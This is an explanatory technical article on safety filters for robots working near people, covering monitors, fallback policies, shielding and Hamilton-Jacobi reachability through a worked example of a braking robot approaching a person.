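# Safety filters for robots near people: control barrier functions, shielding and reachability analysis

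## What a safety filter does

A safety filter is a layer between the program that chooses a robot's actions and the motors that perform them. It checks each command shortly before the motors carry it out. If the command would lead to a predefined failure, such as hitting a person, the filter changes or replaces it; otherwise the filter lets it through unchanged. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such layers on road vehicles, walking robots, manipulator arms, aircraft and spacecraft. Aerospace engineers tend to call this layer "run time assurance", people who train robots by trial and error often call it a "shield", and roboticists mostly call it a "safety filter".

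A safety filter is attractive because it needs only a set of states to stay inside and a model of how the robot and its surroundings move. It does not need a model of what people want from the robot, and in principle it works with any controller, even one that nobody understands.

### The robot, the person and the gap

Suppose a robot is rolling at 1.5 m/s straight towards a person who is standing still. It can brake at up to 2 m/s², and it must keep a gap of at least 0.5 m. This example can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary.

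The *state* is the list of variables that suffice to predict what happens next. Here two will do: the gap $g$ between robot and person, and the robot's speed $v$. The *control input* (also "command" or "action") is whatever the robot can set afresh at each instant, in this case its acceleration $u$, which cannot go below −2 m/s². The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and command into the next state. If the robot issues a new command every $\Delta t$ seconds, then

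$$g_{\text{next}} = g - v\,\Delta t - \tfrac{1}{2}u\,\Delta t^2, \qquad v_{\text{next}} = v + u\,\Delta t.$$

A *disturbance* is anything outside the robot's control that affects the motion. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) include wind, worn motors and errors in the model. Near people, the most important disturbance is the people themselves. Someone walking towards the robot at speed $w$ shortens the gap by a further $w\,\Delta t$ in every cycle. The robot needs 0.75 s to stop from 1.5 m/s, and in that time even a slow walk of 0.5 m/s shortens the gap by a further 0.375 m.

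The *task policy* is the controller that proposes commands to do the robot's job. It may be a hand-written program, a neural network or a human with a joystick. The *failure set* contains the states that someone has declared must never occur, here every state with $g < 0.5$.

From 1.5 m/s the robot needs $v^2/(2 \times 2) = 0.5625$ m to stop, so it has to start braking at full strength by the time the gap is down to 1.0625 m. At full speed with a gap of 0.9 m, it has not failed yet, but no command can prevent the failure. According to *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, the basic difficulty of the whole subject is that an unsafe command rarely causes a violation at once, and instead takes the system into states from which a violation is unavoidable. A check on whether the robot is currently too close would therefore come too late. The filter has to keep the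 robot inside a *safe set*, meaning states outside the failure set from which some policy can keep the robot out of that set for all future time.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention

Largely separate research communities developed the different kinds of filter. Hsu and colleagues reviewed them together and argue that all have the same three parts.

The *fallback policy* is a safety manoeuvre that the filter keeps available. For the rolling robot, it can be as simple as full braking. The *monitor* evaluates the command that the task policy proposes. Formally, it is a function $\Delta(x,u)$ of the state $x$ and the command $u$. A value of zero or more must guarantee that $x$ lies outside the failure set and that, after the robot executes $u$, the fallback can keep it outside that set indefinitely under every disturbance within the assumed bounds. The monitor must therefore reject every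 harmful command, but it may also reject harmless ones, which reduces performance. The *intervention scheme* determines what reaches the motors when a command fails the check. It can switch to the fallback or adjust the command until it passes.

Whenever the fallback's own command would pass the monitor, the filter's output must pass it too. Suppose the robot starts in a state where the fallback's command passes. The filter's output then also passes, which means that the fallback still works from the next state, so the filter has at least one acceptable command to send at the next cycle. The same reasoning applies at every later cycle, so the guarantee holds for as long as the robot runs, regardless of the task policy. Hsu and colleagues note that the fallback may never run, but the filter keeps it available.

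A safety filter works the same way wherever the commands come from, which is easiest to see when they come from a human. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. A collision-avoidance system that the US Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The pilot filled the role of the task policy, and the fallback was a recovery manoeuvre simple enough for engineers to analyse beforehand.

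### One control cycle

Suppose the rolling robot issues ten commands a second, and its sensors report a gap of 1.30 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s. The task policy proposes $u = 0$, which would keep the current speed. The monitor calculates that the gap would be 1.15 m after a tenth of a second, and that full braking from there would stop the robot with 0.5875 m to spare. This is more than the 0.5 m minimum, so the monitor passes the proposed command to the motors.

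A tenth of a second later, the gap is 1.15 m and the task policy again outputs a command to continue. That command would reduce the gap to 1.00 m, and full braking from there would end at 0.4375 m, inside the failure set, so the command fails the check. Full braking from the current state would still stop the robot outside the failure set, as the monitor confirmed one cycle earlier.

A switching filter now sends −2 m/s² to the motors. An adjusting filter finds the command closest to the proposed one that still passes, which here is about −0.80 m/s². The motor controller converts the command into braking torque, the sensors measure the new gap and speed, and the cycle repeats.

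The gentler correction uses up the whole remaining margin, so if the task policy keeps proposing to hold its speed, the next command has to be full braking anyway. If the task policy always proposes to hold the robot's current speed, the switching filter brakes hard for four cycles, lets one command through once the speed has dropped to 0.7 m/s, and then brakes hard again, a pattern engineers call chatter. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe chatter as the main practical drawback of switching, and it is a major reason many designers prefer to optimise the correction.

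### Emergency stops, penalties and planners

Three more familiar safety measures resemble a filter, and the differences matter for what each can promise.

An emergency stop reacts to a button or a tripped sensor and doesn't examine the proposed command. If it trips when the gap reaches 0.5 m, the rolling robot will still be moving at 0.5 m/s when it touches the person. A trigger at 1.0625 m would prevent the collision, but it would also needlessly halt a robot moving at 0.3 m/s, which can stop in about 2 cm. A filter can still use a stop as a last resort. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter for robot arms that alters each action as little as possible and triggers an emergency stop only when no safe action exists. But whether stopping is safe depends on the machine. A two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone, as a safety engineer points out in a Wall Street Journal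 story that Mint carried in 2026.

A penalty in a reward function acts only during training. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, a designer can subtract points for every collision. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this approach, which changes what the learner optimises, from putting a filter around the learner while it trains. The penalty can't stop a bad command from reaching the motors once the robot is at work. It also lets the policy trade safety for reward. If a collision loses 1,000 points and a shortcut causes one in every 10,000 runs, the shortcut raises the average reward whenever it gains more than a tenth of a point per run. The designer can raise the penalty, but a large enough gain can still outweigh any finite penalty, whereas a filter treats the failure set as off limits.

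A planner can also include safety itself, using a single optimisation to find the policy with the best task performance among those that satisfy the safety condition. Hsu and colleagues show that, in principle, the best task policy used with a separate filter performs just as well, provided the filter overrides only commands that would take the state out of the largest possible safe set. Separating the two also saves labour, because engineers can reuse the same filter for each new task.

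They add that for most robots of practical interest nobody can compute this least-restrictive filter, so real filters are more cautious and the equivalence is only approximate. A task policy designed without regard to the filter can also perform poorly when the filter overrides it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that when a policy has learned from human demonstrations, a correction can push the robot into situations that no demonstration covered, where the policy's next proposals may be poor. This doesn't make the person less safe, but the robot may not finish its job.

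### Where the idea came from

The mathematics goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who set out the basic ideas in an internal RAND Corporation paper of November 1951, "Games of pursuit", according to Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*. One player steers to catch, the other steers to escape, and the theory identifies the starting positions from which escape is possible. If the pursuer is a worst-case disturbance and the evader is a robot, those positions form the robot's safe set. In the preface to his 1965 book, reproduced in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, Isaacs says that a run of headline accidents led him to study collision avoidance between ships and aircraft, where the two players cooperate. The layered design has a separate origin in industrial computing. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable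 and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture, which was meant to let factories install new control software without shutting down, even if the software had bugs. In its usual form, a complex controller does the work while a simple, trusted one stands by, and a decision module switches between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, finds the same principle in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach danger, appeared under that name in a 2007 paper by Wieland and Allgöwer, and Ames and colleagues gave them their present form from 2014 on. Computer scientists working on formal verification added shields for reinforcement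 learners in the 2010s.

### Why it matters now

Factories long kept people safe by keeping them away from robots, and some still do. The Mint story describes humanoid robots working inside a Plexiglas cage in an auto-parts factory. Their makers want them to work right beside people, and later in homes, and some of the machines weigh close to 200 pounds. Conventional industrial robots follow fixed rules, but newer ones increasingly run vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into motion. Hobbs and colleagues observed in 2021 that learned controllers are often too complex to allow rigorous guarantees about the controllers themselves. Engineers can test such a policy at length, but they cannot tell from its millions or billions of parameters what it will do next to a person it has never encountered.

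A safety filter's guarantee doesn't depend on the policy it filters. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) adds a filter to a pretrained policy without changing the policy's parameters. A second neural network identifies the hazard in the scene, a detector locates it, and the filter keeps the robot's arm away from an ellipsoid drawn around the hazard. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a neural network as the filter's monitor and gives it the safety rule as a sentence in ordinary language.

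Both designs let a filter cover more, but they also bring back some of the problems the filter was supposed to avoid. If the network identifies the wrong object, the arm will reliably keep its distance from that object instead of the right one. Hsu and colleagues write that learned monitors of this general kind have proved useful in practice but offer no guarantees on their own. So one question about any filter is what it guarantees, and under what assumptions about the robot's brakes, its sensors and the people around it.

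A safety filter also depends on someone's judgement about what to enforce. Wang and colleagues define the constraint set, the complement of the failure set, as encoding specifications "that the designer wants the system to satisfy". The mathematics takes that set as given. The rolling robot's 0.5 m limit doesn't follow from its dynamics; someone chose it, perhaps an engineer or a standards committee. That choice suits some people better than others. A robot that must stay at least half a metre from everyone is reasonable in a warehouse aisle, but it can't help a person who needs lifting out of a chair.

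## Safe sets and fallback policies

### States that are already lost

Once someone has chosen a failure set, engineers have to work out which states still allow the robot to avoid it. The states outside the failure set form the *constraint set*. For the rolling robot and the standing person, it contains every state with a gap of at least 0.5 m. The safe set is smaller because it also excludes states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure, such as full speed at a gap of 0.9 m.

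For the rolling robot, a short formula separates the two sets. Braking at 2 m/s² from speed $v$ takes $v^2/4$ metres, so a robot that brakes fully from now on will come to rest at a gap of

$$s = g - \tfrac{1}{4}v^2.$$

The state is safe exactly when this stopping gap $s$ is at least 0.5 m. The robot therefore needs a current gap of about 0.64 m at 0.75 m/s, 1.0625 m at 1.5 m/s, and 2.75 m at 3 m/s. Reversing does not help a robot that is already too close to stop in time, because it must stop before it can move backwards.

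### Controlled invariance

At ten commands a second, a robot makes 288,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and no monitor can simulate them all in advance. Control theorists avoid the problem with a property that concerns only one step. A set $\Omega$ is *controlled invariant* if there is some policy $\pi$ for which

$$f(x, \pi(x)) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega,$$

where $f$ is the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state. If no single step under $\pi$ leaves the set, then the next step also starts inside it, and so does every step after that. A safe set is a controlled invariant set that does not overlap the failure set.

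The states with $s \ge 0.5$ pass this test when the policy is full braking. Full braking reduces $g$ and $v^2/4$ by the same amount, so $s$ stays constant until the robot stops.

The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, because from each state the robot can follow the policy of whichever set it is in. There is therefore a single largest safe set, called the *maximal safe set* $\Omega^*$ or the viability kernel. The second name comes from Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, which studies how systems can stay within limits. For the rolling robot, $\Omega^*$ is the set with $s \ge 0.5$, because no command can increase $s$ while the robot is moving forwards. Few robots have a formula this simple, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes $\Omega^*$ for the others.

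In 1942, Mitio Nagumo showed that a set can be tested for invariance by checking only its edge. For a set with a smooth edge, the state stays inside forever if and only if, at every point on the edge, its direction of motion points inwards or along the edge. On the edge of the rolling robot's safe set, full braking moves the state along the edge, and any gentler command moves it out. Inside the set, away from the edge, every command is safe for at least a moment, so a filter can leave the task policy's commands unchanged there.

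Wabersich and colleagues note that the theorem has no general version for systems that move in discrete steps. In the earlier control cycle example, one more tenth of a second at constant speed would have carried the state across the edge between two checks. A monitor that runs at fixed intervals therefore has to check where the state will be at the end of the next cycle.

### The robot that never moves

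A robot standing still, clear of everyone, is in a safe set because it can stay there forever by doing nothing. But as Hsu and colleagues remark, customers might not want a robot that never moves. It is usually easy to find a safe set, but hard to find one large enough for the robot to work in.

The safe set's size depends on the fallback the designer chooses. Suppose the rolling robot carries a tray of drinks, and the designer chooses a gentle fallback that brakes at 0.5 m/s². Stopping from 1.5 m/s then takes 2.25 m, so the filter has to intervene at a gap of 2.75 m instead of the 1.0625 m that full braking allows. Both sets are safe, but when the person is 2 m away, the gentle fallback limits the robot to about 1.2 m/s, half the speed that full braking allows.

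Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic. Legged and wheeled robots can have the same trouble in crowds, where roboticists call it the freezing robot problem.

### What a guarantee covers

Suppose the person can now walk towards the robot at up to 0.5 m/s instead of standing still. A robot that can only brake then has no safe set, because the person can walk right up to it after it has stopped. The designer must either let the robot back away or change the failure set, for instance by counting a gap under 0.5 m as a failure only while the robot is moving. With that change, the required gap at full speed rises to 1.4375 m, because the person covers 0.375 m while the robot stops. If the designer assumes a top walking speed of 1 m/s, the required gap rises to 1.8125 m.

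This is a *robust* guarantee. It covers every disturbance in a bounded set $D$, however unlikely, and it covers nothing outside that set. A *probabilistic* guarantee starts instead from a distribution over disturbances and requires

$$P(x_k \notin F \text{ for all } k \ge 0) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $F$ is the failure set and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. With $\delta$ above zero, the robot may hit someone even when every assumption in the model holds.

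Some methods bound the probability of failure only over a limited period, or separately for each cycle. For example, at ten cycles a second, a limit of one in a million per cycle allows about a 3.5% chance that the robot fails within an hour, if failures in different cycles are independent.

Hsu and colleagues think probabilistic guarantees suit robots such as vacuum cleaners, where uncertainty is high but the stakes are low. They are warier of using them for driving because a statistical assessment can miss rare, extreme events. A robust guarantee covers such events only if the designer includes them in $D$. If $D$ only includes speeds up to 1 m/s, the guarantee does not hold for a child who runs at the robot at 3 m/s.

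A self-driving car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which its engineers claim it is safe, and may specify the weather, region, time of day and kind of road. Hsu and colleagues extend the idea to any robot, and use it to answer the objection that formal guarantees aim at an impossible "absolute safety". They argue that a guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular kind of failure.

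The rolling robot's domain would include a level floor, working sensors, a limit on people's walking speed and brakes that deliver 2 m/s². If a wet floor cuts the braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.75 m to stop. A filter that starts full braking at 1.0625 m brings it to rest 0.31 m from the standing person. The proof is still correct, but the robot no longer meets its assumptions. A domain is useful only if someone can tell when the robot has left it, and a wet floor is easy to miss.

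### Separating safety from the task

If engineers had the maximal safe set, they could design the filter without knowing the robot's job. $U_s(x)$ is the set of commands that keep the next state inside $\Omega^*$ under every disturbance in $D$. When the rolling robot is at full speed and 1.30 m from the standing person, $U_s$ even includes accelerating at 1 m/s². One cycle later, at 1.15 m, it includes only braking at about 0.80 m/s² or harder.

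A *perfect filter* passes every command in $U_s(x)$ unchanged and replaces any other command with one from $U_s(x)$. The perfect-filter proposition of Hsu and colleagues is the result, mentioned earlier, that separating safety from the task in this way costs no performance. The reason is short. A policy that guarantees safety can use only commands in $U_s(x)$, since any other command might take the robot to a state from which nobody can rule out failure. The filter passes all the commands in $U_s(x)$, so it never interferes with the best safe policy. (Whether a filter designed without reference to the task is also neutral between people's values is a separate question.)

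*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers robots that learn by trial and error. It requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, whereas many methods for safe reinforcement learning only limit violations on average. The paper proves that if a perfect filter corrects every action during training, the robot stays safe throughout, and any learning algorithm that would normally converge still does. With enough training, the policy and filter together come arbitrarily close to the best safe performance.

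The idea was tested on a simulated three-wheeled car in a walled square. In one task the car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it tried to circle quickly without hitting the walls. One filter simulated a learned fallback policy forward until the car stopped, and the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. Another filter used a neural network's estimate of how safe each action was. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard training methods without a filter did. With either filter, the final policies matched or beat those from the standard methods.

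These results support the claim that filtering need not make a robot worse at its task, but only for filters that leave the robot enough freedom to act. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, but the experiments could only approximate one and used only stationary obstacles.

### Keeping the fallback available

A filter can also be safe without the maximal safe set. The safety filter theorem of Hsu and colleagues requires only that a fallback works from the starting state and that every command leaves the fallback available. *Model predictive shielding* is the simplest example. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can bring the robot to a known safe resting state within $N$ steps, without a failure on the way. For the rolling robot, this gives the switching filter from the earlier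 control cycle, except that it simulates up to $N$ cycles of full braking instead of calculating the stopping distance.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest with enough room, so its first state is recoverable. Suppose its present state is recoverable. If the task policy's command passes the check, the simulation has shown that the robot can brake safely from the next state. If the command fails the check, the robot brakes, and the next state lies on a path that leads to a safe stop. The next state is recoverable in either case, and so is every later one.

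Bastani points out that the guarantee also holds if the simulation runs out of time, because the filter can then treat the check as failed and use the fallback. But he assumes that the simulation matches the real robot exactly and that the robot knows where the obstacles are.

The number of cycles the filter simulates limits how fast the robot may move. Full braking from 1.5 m/s takes 0.75 s, so the filter has to simulate eight cycles to confirm a stop from that speed. If it simulates only five, it can confirm a stop only from speeds up to 1 m/s, and it will hold the robot to that limit even in an empty hall.

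A walking robot or a quadcopter needs active control even at rest. Bastani therefore splits the fallback into a recovery policy, which brings the robot to a resting state, and a second controller that holds it there. He tested this on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. He trained the task policy on runs of 200 steps, then ran it for 1,000. Over the longer runs, the task policy alone almost never kept the pole within the permitted angle, but with the shield the pole stayed within the limit in every state he sampled. A shield without the recovery policy was just as safe, but it kept the cart in its resting states, so the cart hardly moved.

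### Fallbacks under uncertainty

When the model is inexact, one simulated path isn't enough, so the filter can compute the *forward-reachable set*, meaning all the states the robot might be in at each future moment under any disturbance in $D$. Hsu and colleagues show that the induction still works if this whole set stays clear of the failure set and ends inside a known safe set. Suppose the rolling robot's brakes deliver between 1.5 and 2 m/s², and the person may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. In the worst case, the robot needs 1 s and 0.75 m to stop, while the person covers 0.5 m. If the robot can fail only while moving, the filter has to start braking at a distance of 1.75 m.

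The dynamics model can also be learned from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models (2026)* uses a learned model with uncertainty estimates, and its safety proof depends on an analysis of that uncertainty and on the backup controller. The proof makes no assumption about the learned task policy, but someone still has to supply a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller works.

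Braking also helps a robot that cannot see everything. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot that treats all unseen space as occupied and accepts a command only if it could still stop within the space it has seen to be free. The guarantee holds because the known free space can only grow, which requires a static environment. If a person steps into space already marked as free, the proof no longer applies.

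### Better fallbacks and later switches

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a new fallback at every cycle. It looks for a sequence of commands that satisfies the constraints, ends in a known safe set, and starts as close as possible to the command the task policy proposed. If a search fails, the robot can follow the rest of the last plan that worked. Wabersich and colleagues compared several filters on a simulated upright pendulum, using a six-second input meant to push it past its limits. A predictive filter that looked 20 steps ahead changed the commands least. The same filter with only two steps changed them most, because from many states it could not find a plan that reached its small final safe set in time. The longer search needed far more computation.

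It also matters when the filter plans to switch to the fallback. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with the same limits as the rolling robot, 1.5 m/s and 2 m/s². An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at 3 m/s, so a robot that only brakes will get hit. The fallback is to drive into a recess in the wall and wait.

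Model predictive shielding let the task policy's command through in 55.3% of cycles, but the robot kept retreating to the recess and never reached its goal. The same happened with a filter that adjusts commands so that the robot can always retreat at once. That filter left only 28.8% of commands unchanged. A third filter, *gatekeeper*, searches up to ten seconds ahead for the latest moment when the robot could still switch safely to the fallback policy. It left 87.5% of commands unchanged, and the robot reached the goal. On the way, the robot may pass through states from which it can no longer get back to the recess in time but can reach the goal, where it is also safe. Model predictive shielding rejects those states because it checks only a switch after the next cycle.

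Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper passes every command that model predictive shielding would pass, which is a stronger result than their five simulated trials per scenario. One of the team, Dimitra Panagou, helped develop gatekeeper. Gatekeeper has a drawback for learned controllers, because it has to predict what the task policy will do for several seconds, while model predictive shielding needs only the policy's next command. If the policy acts on camera images, gatekeeper has to predict those too, and if the prediction is wrong, the planned switch to the fallback policy may come too late.

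## Hamilton-Jacobi reachability: computing the largest safe set

A one-line formula gives the rolling robot's maximal safe set, but no such formula exists for a robot that steers, carries a swinging load or shares the floor with moving people. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of differential equation it uses, computes the set numerically. For every state, it calculates how close the robot will come to failure if it takes the best possible actions and everything outside its control behaves in the worst possible way.

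### A game over distance

Robust safety is modelled as a pursuit game in which the controller is the evader and the disturbance is the pursuer, acting within bounds set by the designer, such as a person's top walking speed. Designers plan for the worst disturbance because a controller that can handle it can handle every other behaviour within the bounds, not because they expect pedestrians to try to collide with the robot.

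The game is awkward to solve because its only outcomes are failure and no failure, so the result doesn't show which of two losing moves came closer to working. Hsu and colleagues explain that Isaacs replaced this kind of win-or-lose contest, which he called a "game of kind", with a "game of degree", in which the players compete over a number. In a chase, the number is the smallest distance ever reached between the two players, which the pursuer tries to reduce and the evader tries to increase. If it falls below the capture radius, the pursuer has also won the original game, and the best strategies for the new game are also best for the original.

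A *margin function* $m(x)$ is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. For the rolling robot, the margin is the gap minus 0.5 m. The *safety value function* $V(x)$ is the lowest margin that will ever occur, starting from state $x$, if both sides play as well as they can. The maximal safe set is the set of states with $V(x) \ge 0$.

The largest safe set can depend on what each player knows. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) assumes that the disturbance can react to the robot's current command but not to later ones. This assumption is cautious because a controller that is safe against such a disturbance is also safe against one with less information, and real pedestrians rarely know even the robot's current command.

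### Working backwards

In discrete time, the computation starts at some horizon $H$ and works back towards the present, one control cycle at a time:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, m(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}, \qquad V_H(x) = m(x).$$

In the formula, $f(x,u,d)$ is the next state, and $V_{k+1}$ is the worst margin from that state to the horizon. The inner minimum selects the disturbance that makes this margin smallest, and the maximum selects the command with the best worst case. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the result and the present margin, because a robot that enters the failure set has failed even if it gets out again. At the horizon, no future steps remain, so the value is the present margin.

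The rolling robot is moving at full speed, 0.9 m from the standing person, and runs ten control cycles a second. Its present margin is 0.4 m. Under full braking, the value is 0.26 m with a lookahead of one cycle, 0.14 m with two, 0.04 m with three and −0.04 m with four, so four cycles are enough to show that the state is already outside the safe set. From seven cycles on, the value stays at −0.16 m. The true value is −0.1625 m, because the robot stops between two checks. The difference is tiny here, but Hsu and colleagues warn that users of a discrete-time model must also make sure the robot is safe between time steps.

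A computer can't repeat this for infinitely many states, so it covers the state space with a grid and stores the margin at every grid point. For each step backwards, it tries the available commands against the available disturbances at every point and looks up the stored value at each resulting state, interpolating between grid points. It finds the lowest value the disturbances can produce for each command, then takes the highest of these across all commands. The new stored value is either this result or the point's present margin, whichever is smaller. The computation stops when the stored values no longer change.

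The finished table also gives a fallback policy $\pi^*$, which in each state sends the command that achieves the maximum in the recursion. This is an advantage over model predictive shielding, where the designer must supply the fallback and a poor choice shrinks the safe set.

If the time step shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*,

$$\min\Big\{\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\ \ m(x) - V \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = m(x),$$

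where $f$ now stands for the state's rate of change and $T$ for the final time. At least one of the two terms must be zero. Either the value stays constant while both sides play optimally, or the present margin is already the worst one. $V$ usually has kinks where its gradient doesn't exist, so mathematicians use a generalised notion of solution, the viscosity solution. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the sign of the solution to an equation of this kind identifies the states from which one player can force the system into a target set.

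### The rolling robot's value function

With a person standing still and the robot moving forwards at speed $v$, full braking is the best the robot can do, and the worst margin occurs when it stops. So

$$V = \text{gap} - 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{4}v^2.$$

At a gap of 1.5 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, $V$ is 0.4375 m. Every command passes, because even accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second would leave a value of about 0.12 m. Derajić works through the same example with a wall instead of a person and points out that the value can never exceed the present margin. Here the value is smaller than the margin by $v^2/4$, the braking distance.

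The inner minimum starts to matter once the person can walk. Suppose they can approach at up to $w$ metres per second, and the robot can reverse and has clear floor behind it. In the worst case, the gap shrinks until the robot is backing away as fast as the person advances, which gives

$$V = \text{gap} - 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{4}(v+w)^2.$$

With $w$ at 0.5 m/s, the value of the same state falls from 0.4375 m to zero, and the robot must brake at once. The computation takes $w$ as given, and whether real people keep to any such bound has to be tested empirically.

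### Braking at the last moment

The value function leads directly to a switching filter:

$$\phi(x,u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge 0,\\ \pi^*(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With an exact $V$, this is the least-restrictive, or perfect, filter. If it could check continuously, it would let the robot roll towards the standing person at full speed until the gap was 1.0625 m, where $V$ reaches zero, and then apply the full 2 m/s² of braking without slowing it gradually first. Intervening only at this boundary gives the task policy as much freedom as possible, but it also makes the correction as late and as hard as possible.

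A task policy that keeps driving the robot towards the edge of the safe set causes the chatter described earlier. In continuous time, the filter could switch infinitely often in a finite period. Wabersich and colleagues recommend running the fallback for a short minimum time whenever it starts. That time needs tuning, because chatter persists if it is very short and the task policy is rarely in control if it is long. Engineers can also blend the two commands gradually as $V$ approaches its limit, or use $V$ as a control barrier function, which restricts the robot's approach before it reaches the edge.

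Wabersich and colleagues tested the switching version on a simulated pendulum, a 2 kg mass balanced upright on a 1 m rod. The pendulum had to stay within 0.3 radians of vertical, but the motor could supply only 3 newton-metres. That is enough to hold the pendulum still up to about 0.15 radians, so resting positions beyond that angle were already unsafe. They computed $V$ on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. The resulting safe set contained those of a hand-designed switching filter and a control barrier function. It also led to fewer interventions and less chatter than the hand-designed filter.

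To allow for numerical error, the reachability filter stepped in when $V$ fell to 0.02 instead of zero, so it did not use the whole safe set. This is legitimate because the states with $V \ge \epsilon$ form a controlled invariant set for any $\epsilon \ge 0$, so from each of them the system can keep a margin of at least $\epsilon$ forever. However, the predictive filter with a 20-step horizon then had a slightly larger safe set than the reachability filter, even though reachability analysis is meant to find the largest one.

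### The limit of about six variables

The pendulum has two state variables and its grid has 20,301 points. Each additional variable multiplies the number of points by the number of values the grid uses for it. If computation time grows in proportion to the number of points, adding a third variable with 100 values would lengthen the one-minute computation to more than an hour and a half, and going up to six variables would lengthen it to about 190 years. Even with a coarser grid of 30 values per variable, six variables need 729 million points and seven need about 22 billion.

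This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, and Derajić puts it at five or six. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 (an angle and a speed for each joint), and including a nearby person adds more.

Some problems split into smaller ones that a grid can handle. It also helps to describe an obstacle by its position relative to the robot, as the gap does for the rolling robot. Collision then corresponds to the same region of the state space wherever the two are, so one solution covers every obstacle that has the same shape and moves in the same way. The drawback is that this solution considers only one obstacle at a time. A robot may be able to back away from a person in front, or move away from a person behind, but not do both at once.

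Another difficulty, which Derajić notes, is that each solution holds only for the obstacle layout used to compute it. Even a small problem can take seconds or minutes to solve, while a robot moving through an unfamiliar building encounters a new layout many times a minute.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

Bansal and Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2021) stores the value function in a neural network instead of a table. The network takes a state and a time and outputs a value. Training needs no examples of correct answers. The computer picks random states, inserts the network's output into the variational inequality, and adjusts the network to bring the left-hand side closer to zero. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives the form of the network's output as

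$$V_\theta(x,t) = m(x) + (T-t)\,\Pi_\theta(x,t),$$

where $\Pi_\theta$ is the trained part. At the final time $T$ the second term vanishes, so the network always has the correct value there, and training gradually extends the solution backwards from that point.

DeepReach needs the equations of motion, but adversarial reinforcement learning needs only a simulator or the robot itself. In *ISAACS* (2023), Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac train two policies against each other, one to keep the robot safe and one to produce the most harmful disturbances it can. A third network estimates the value. Hsu and colleagues demonstrate a four-legged robot that uses a policy trained this way to stay on its feet when a person kicks it.

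Scoring the game by distance instead of by who wins, as Isaacs did, also helps in training. A learner that receives a signal only when it fails learns slowly and has to fail often. If it receives a continuous margin, such as distance, it can also learn from near misses.

Learning the value function can produce a wrong solution. For an infinite horizon, the recursion sets $V(x)$ equal to the smaller of $m(x)$ and the best worst-case value at the next state. Any constant function whose value is below every margin also satisfies this, and a negative constant labels every state unsafe. A grid computation avoids such solutions by starting from $m$ and working backwards. Reinforcement learners often discount the future slightly, which leaves only one solution. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* builds on this discounted version, using a network's summaries of camera images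 as states.

Both kinds of network lose the guarantee. *ConDR* (2026) points out that neural methods recover the exact value function only in the limit where the error in the equation vanishes over the whole domain. Training in practice doesn't reach that limit, and a small error in the value matters most near the edge of the safe set, where it can change the sign of $V$. If a network overestimates the rolling robot's value by 0.1 m, the filter brakes 0.1 m too late and the robot stops 0.4 m from the person. An underestimate of the same size only makes it brake early. Adversarial training can be expected to produce overestimates if the disturbance policy hasn't found the worst disturbance, because the value is then learned against an opponent that is too weak.

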